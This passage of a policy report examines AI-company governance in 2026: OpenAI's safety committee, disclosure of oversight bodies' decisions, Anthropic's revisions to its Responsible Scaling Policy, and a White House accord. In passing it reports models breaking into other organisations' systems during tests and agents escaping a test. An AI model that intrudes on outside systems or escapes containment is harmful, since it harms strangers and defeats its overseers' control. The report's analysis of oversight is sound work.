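- whether OpenAI would still stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and what it has done to prepare for this;
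- whether the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights would survive a flotation;
- which directors the company considers independent, and by what standard.

OpenAI could answer the points about definitions, independence and going public mostly by publishing existing text. Questions about how the committee has used its powers are harder, because OpenAI would have to describe events that may embarrass it. The request for figures is useful because almost any company could claim that its safety committee has "appropriate resources". If OpenAI reported, for example, that the committee had two full-time analysts and a budget of $3 million, critics could debate whether that was enough and check the following year whether it had grown.

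The press had apparently not covered any such report by mid-November 2026, so OpenAI had probably not published one, or had done so very quietly. Not For Private Gain expected the report around the first anniversary of the restructuring, in late October. If OpenAI is instead counting by calendar year, early 2027 would be a reasonable date. The campaigners' eight points therefore remain unanswered.

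Better questions won't fix another weakness of the report, which is that the company has to write it although the nonprofit is supposed to supervise the company. A member of the SSC who thought management had briefed the committee too late would have to rely on management to report the complaint. The committee could write its own chapter, which the company would have to publish unedited apart from agreed redactions. DeepMind Health's reviewers published their own annual reports, though they had much less formal power than the committee.

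In the meantime, campaigners judge OpenAI by what they can see. *OpenAI Report Card*, which marks the first year of the agreements, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Its case rests largely on the two boards' overlapping membership, because outsiders can check who sits on each board. It also suggests that Christiano's appointment looked more like a PR move than proactive governance, since it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. This is possible, but the timing would also make sense if a serious incident had persuaded the Foundation that it needed a safety expert. The nonprofit's records could help show which explanation is right.

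### Asking how a body has used its powers

Critics can ask for a short yearly record of how a governance body was used, rather than all its minutes. The record would show how often the company consulted the body, how often the body objected or caused a delay, and how often it was overruled. For a committee that reviews releases, it should also give the number of releases and how much notice members had. The table compares two invented committees with identical formal powers.

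| In one year | Committee A | Committee B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major releases reviewed | 10 | 10 |
| Typical notice before launch | 30 days | 3 days |
| Requests for more evidence | 14 | 1 |
| Releases delayed | 3, by 40 days in total | 0 |
| Objections that management overruled | 1 | 0 |

Committee B delayed none of the ten releases, but this is weak evidence on its own, because all ten may have been safe. The three days' notice is more worrying, since members with other jobs could hardly have examined a model in that time. Committee A's overruled objection looks bad for the company, but it also shows that the members were willing to disagree. If the record gave the reason, readers could judge who had the better argument.

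Anthropic's Trust would need a different record because it doesn't approve releases. It could publish how many times trustees asked the company for information and how many times the company refused. It could also report how long each board seat was empty and whether the company had objected to any candidate, which would help explain the long vacancies.

Figures like these are easy to manipulate. A chief executive who wants a clean record can ask members to raise concerns by phone, so that nothing counts as a formal objection. A count of OpenAI's formal delays would already miss the many informal ones that Kolter described. The record should include any request, formal or informal, that moved a launch date. The oversight body should keep the record itself, and someone outside the company should be able to compare it with the minutes. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could do this at their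 regular meetings with the nonprofit.

Some details would be dangerous or unfair to publish immediately. The company could withhold them for a fixed period, as long as it disclosed at once that it had withheld something and why. For example, the first record might report that the committee delayed one model by 12 days over a security concern. A year later, or once engineers had fixed the problem, the company would add the model's name and the nature of the concern. Any extension should need approval from someone outside the company's management.

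Institutions with more sensitive business already do something similar. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Bernanke, now an Anthropic trustee, ran those meetings for eight years. OpenAI has accepted part of the principle, since its protocols for outside assessors working inside the company cover publication and "responsible disclosure periods".

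### What secrecy can justify

The best reason for secrecy is security. An account of how agents escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack, and the date of an unreleased model's training run could help thieves plan. Security therefore justifies withholding technical findings, sometimes for a long time, but not the number of committee members who must agree to stop a release, because knowing that doesn't help an attacker.

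A committee member may hesitate to suggest that a popular model is dangerous if a journalist will quote the remark next month, and an employee may hesitate even more. So there is a good case for keeping names, individual votes and verbatim minutes private for years. But outcomes are less sensitive than discussions, and publishing a yearly count of delays would put little pressure on anyone to stay quiet. It might even encourage members to object, if they knew the public would otherwise see zero delays year after year.

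Litigation is probably the reason for secrecy that company lawyers care about most. Brockman's private notes became evidence in Musk's case, and OpenAI is now defending itself against California's lawsuit. If OpenAI reported that management had overruled the committee before an accident, plaintiffs would use the report against it. The risk is real, and a company might respond by consulting the committee less or writing less down. It can reasonably keep legal advice and the details of live disputes private. But the risk of a lawsuit is a poor reason to hide the contract or the written consent, because their terms are the same whether or not anyone sues, and a court could order OpenAI to hand over the documents anyway.

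Companies can also cite commercial confidentiality. This is a good reason to withhold prices and launch dates, which would help competitors, but not the rules for appointing a trustee. Securities regulation makes a similar distinction. According to Rijo, the rule behind Anthropic's redactions lets a company leave out information that it treats as private and that is not material to investors.

### What the law already requires

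California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As enacted, the law requires the framework to describe the internal governance practices that make sure the company follows it. Companies face penalties for breaking their frameworks, but they decide which practices to describe. A company whose framework never mentions its safety committee can ignore the committee without breaking the framework. The law also does not require developers to report how often such a committee objected.

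SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to a record of an oversight body's decisions. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least every quarter. At OpenAI, those are the company's directors. Kolter isn't one of them, so his right to see the safety information they receive depends on the restructuring agreements.

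Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or describe any oversight body in it. Delaware stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can also ask to inspect board and committee minutes, though the company can insist on confidentiality. Such a request could cover the minutes of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, because the committee is part of the company's board. It would probably not cover the minutes of the Trust or of OpenAI's committee, since both sets of minutes belong to separate organisations.

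OpenAI's nonprofit has to file a public tax return covering its directors' pay, its dealings with insiders and significant changes to its governing documents. The return can arrive almost 11 months after the end of the year it describes.

Listed companies have to disclose more than private ones, and sooner. Anthropic must now report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic has to describe the disagreement. When Kreps left in May 2026, before the flotation, outsiders had to guess why. If another director left now and Anthropic's report mentioned no disagreement, outsiders would have fairly good evidence that there wasn't one.

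Investors have their own reasons to want more disclosure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. They will want to know whether a safety delay or weak demand caused a bad quarter, so their interests overlap here with those of safety campaigners.

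The rule about departures covers directors but not trustees. If two of Anthropic's five trustees resigned because the company had refused to give them test results, Anthropic might still have to disclose this as important news for investors, but its own lawyers would first decide whether it had to. Anthropic could close the gap by promising to publish any trustee's reasons for resigning, in the trustee's own words.

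## How written safety pledges have fared

The case for structural demands rests on the worry that management can rewrite its own promises. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, and OpenAI published a second, narrower set of promises alongside its first. Both companies also paused some of their work that summer, but only partly because of their written promises.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

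Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards against misuse and theft that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to the company's explanation in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this commitment "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work falls behind.

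Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the promise changed, set out what the company would do if one of its models became capable enough to need the third level of security before that security was in place. Anthropic would have had to monitor any new model during training and pause if it became as capable as the first. If temporary measures could not reduce the risk enough, the company would have deleted the first model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

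A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered them, it would publicly acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to regulate them.

In its post announcing the next version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced third-level safeguards in May 2025. It also believes its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

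But Anthropic also relaxed some requirements around the time they became difficult to meet. According to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline, and the next version allowed six months. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month third-level safeguards came into use, it stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

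Anthropic had sensible explanations. It thought longer intervals would produce better tests, and that very few employees could steal a model anyway. Still, a company that can amend a requirement just before or after missing it will rarely be in breach for long. When the newsletter Obsolete raised a similar concern in 2025, a spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update its commitments "at any time" and pointed to its procedure for making changes, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board decides after consulting the Trust.

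### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from more demanding safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

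Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions.

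Suppose that Anthropic is about to finish such a model, and a rival that publishes little about its safeguards seems to be about three months behind. Anthropic can't show that it is far ahead or that the rival is careful, so neither promise applies. Under the 2025 version, it would have had to pause until its own safeguards were ready, unless it concluded that the rival was a serious danger. Uncertainty about competitors, which used to favour pausing, now leaves Anthropic free to continue. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

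The company's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Anthropic gave three more reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
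- The US government had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The RAND Corporation, for example, has described its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

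Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite and joined Anthropic after it made the original promises, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals make pausing hard.

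The competition argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the general promise, because the footnote already dealt with careless rivals. Anthropic's stronger argument is that it might have been unable to build the required safeguards on its own, however much it spent. A company in that position can wait for others to help, perhaps for years, or admit that it won't wait. Anthropic admitted this before it had broken the promise, which is better than quietly declaring that every new model falls below the threshold. But the public lost a commitment that many had treated as firm. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

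### What the board and the Trust did

The procedure required the board's approval, but the Trust had only a right to be consulted. Anthropic has not published the trustees' advice, so they may have supported the change, opposed it or obtained concessions.

When the new policy took effect in February 2026, the Trust had elected at most half of Anthropic's board, so its directors could not have outvoted the others to save the pledge. There is no sign that they wanted to. Anthropic announced a Trust-appointed majority seven weeks later, on 14 April, but the Trust's directors did not restore the pledge during their short majority.

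The Trust did gain some rights over the policy's new procedures. Since 29 April, according to Anthropic, trustees can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers and has to brief them regularly. Anthropic announced this about two weeks after the Trust gained its majority, which may be a coincidence.

Version 3.0 also gave the Trust a more direct power, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as an additional commitment to oversight in special cases. Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a Risk Report. But if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The trustees could refuse approval without first replacing any directors.

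The approval right is a real check on the argument most likely to be used to excuse a dangerous release, but it has gaps. The responsible scaling officer interprets the policy, so an employee may decide whether the argument played a "major role". Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so a model could reach customers before the trustees see the report that covers it. The board also need only consult the people who hold the approval right before removing it.

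Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes after version 3.0 were small, and some were improvements. In April the company clarified that it could still pause even where it had not promised to. The July version guarantees the full text of each Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had received it. Anthropic cited its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change is reasonable for security, but fewer people will be able to notice if the public version omits something important.

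Anthropic also changed its notice rule. In 2025 it promised to publish a new version before any change took effect, but in version 3.0 it promises only to publish by the effective date. It announced version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect, so outsiders had at most a few hours to object to the end of the pause promise. Thirty days' notice might not have saved the promise, but it would have given employees and trustees time to argue in public.

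### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy regulators. It kept its broader Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. Not For Private Gain lists four commitments that the newer document lacks or weakens.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that reach the "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
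| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models that only OpenAI uses | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI can fairly reply that a document written to comply with a law only needs to contain what the law requires. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. But California can penalise breaches of these documents, which gives OpenAI a reason to promise less in its own. The law may therefore encourage companies to put their more ambitious commitments elsewhere. Omitting internal models looks particularly unfortunate after the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

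By September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was 17 months old and outdated. It did not mention the 2025 restructuring or the safety committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to leave it unchanged, so this isn't clearly a broken promise.

The missing safeguards for Critical models are a more serious problem. OpenAI had left them out of the framework because it planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might already have reached it, and on 18 August it promised to adopt new safeguards and update the framework. When Not For Private Gain reported in early September, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical but had not published the update. At the end of that month the company was still working on rules for its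 largest training runs. It is unclear whether it has since finished the update.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer and again in September, as described earlier. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

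The companies had reasons to do this besides their written promises. Both had just learned that their models could attack strangers, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Anthropic paused after withdrawing its general promise, so it was evidently willing to slow down without one.

OpenAI's promise may have mattered more. Not For Private Gain counts the pause in some of the work on Astra as evidence that the Preparedness Framework was still in effect. The framework gave staff a category, Critical, that they had already agreed was alarming, but it did not specify how to make such a model safe enough for work to continue. During the pause, OpenAI chose isolated test environments, tighter network access, stronger encryption and extra monitoring, which the campaigners call improvised. These measures may have been good, but OpenAI had not set a standard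 for judging them before it had a launch at stake.

The pauses are also evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument. In February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulators. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily slowed part of their work. But these pauses were short and followed embarrassing incidents, and a company might find a year's delay harder to survive. Anthropic still makes the argument about longer slowdowns. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but leaving any wider slowdown to the industry as a whole.

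### A pledge to build structures

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Critics had asked for similar measures as structural demands on each company, but the accord is a voluntary pledge that nobody can enforce in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month.

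OpenAI already had a safety committee, so it could meet that part of the accord without changing anything. Anthropic described its own safety and risk committee in the prospectus it filed four weeks later, though it may have created the committee earlier. OpenAI's November agreement to let four research groups work inside the company is the closest known step towards an outside auditor, but assessors who study models don't necessarily check whether a company follows its rules. It is unclear what Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have set up since signing.

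A company could probably satisfy the reported terms with a committee of its own directors that meets twice a year and has no power to stop anything. The accord would constrain companies more if each signatory wrote the committee's powers into its charter, where a later board could not simply drop them.

The table compares how easily each company could change its promises, including the 2026 pauses, which were decisions more than pledges.

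| Pledge | Who can change it | Notice of a change | Who can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Publication before the change takes effect | The Trust can advise against it, but not block it |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | The same people | Publication on or before the effective date | The same, though the Trust can also refuse to approve some Risk Reports |
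| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | None known | Perhaps the Safety and Security Committee, depending on its unpublished contract |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | California law requires publication of major changes, with reasons, within 30 days | California can penalise breaches of the current text, but can't insist on the old one |
| The 2026 pauses | Management, as far as is known | None known | At OpenAI, perhaps the Safety and Security Committee |
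| White House accord | Each signatory, by ceasing to comply | None known | Nobody with a legal right to enforce it |
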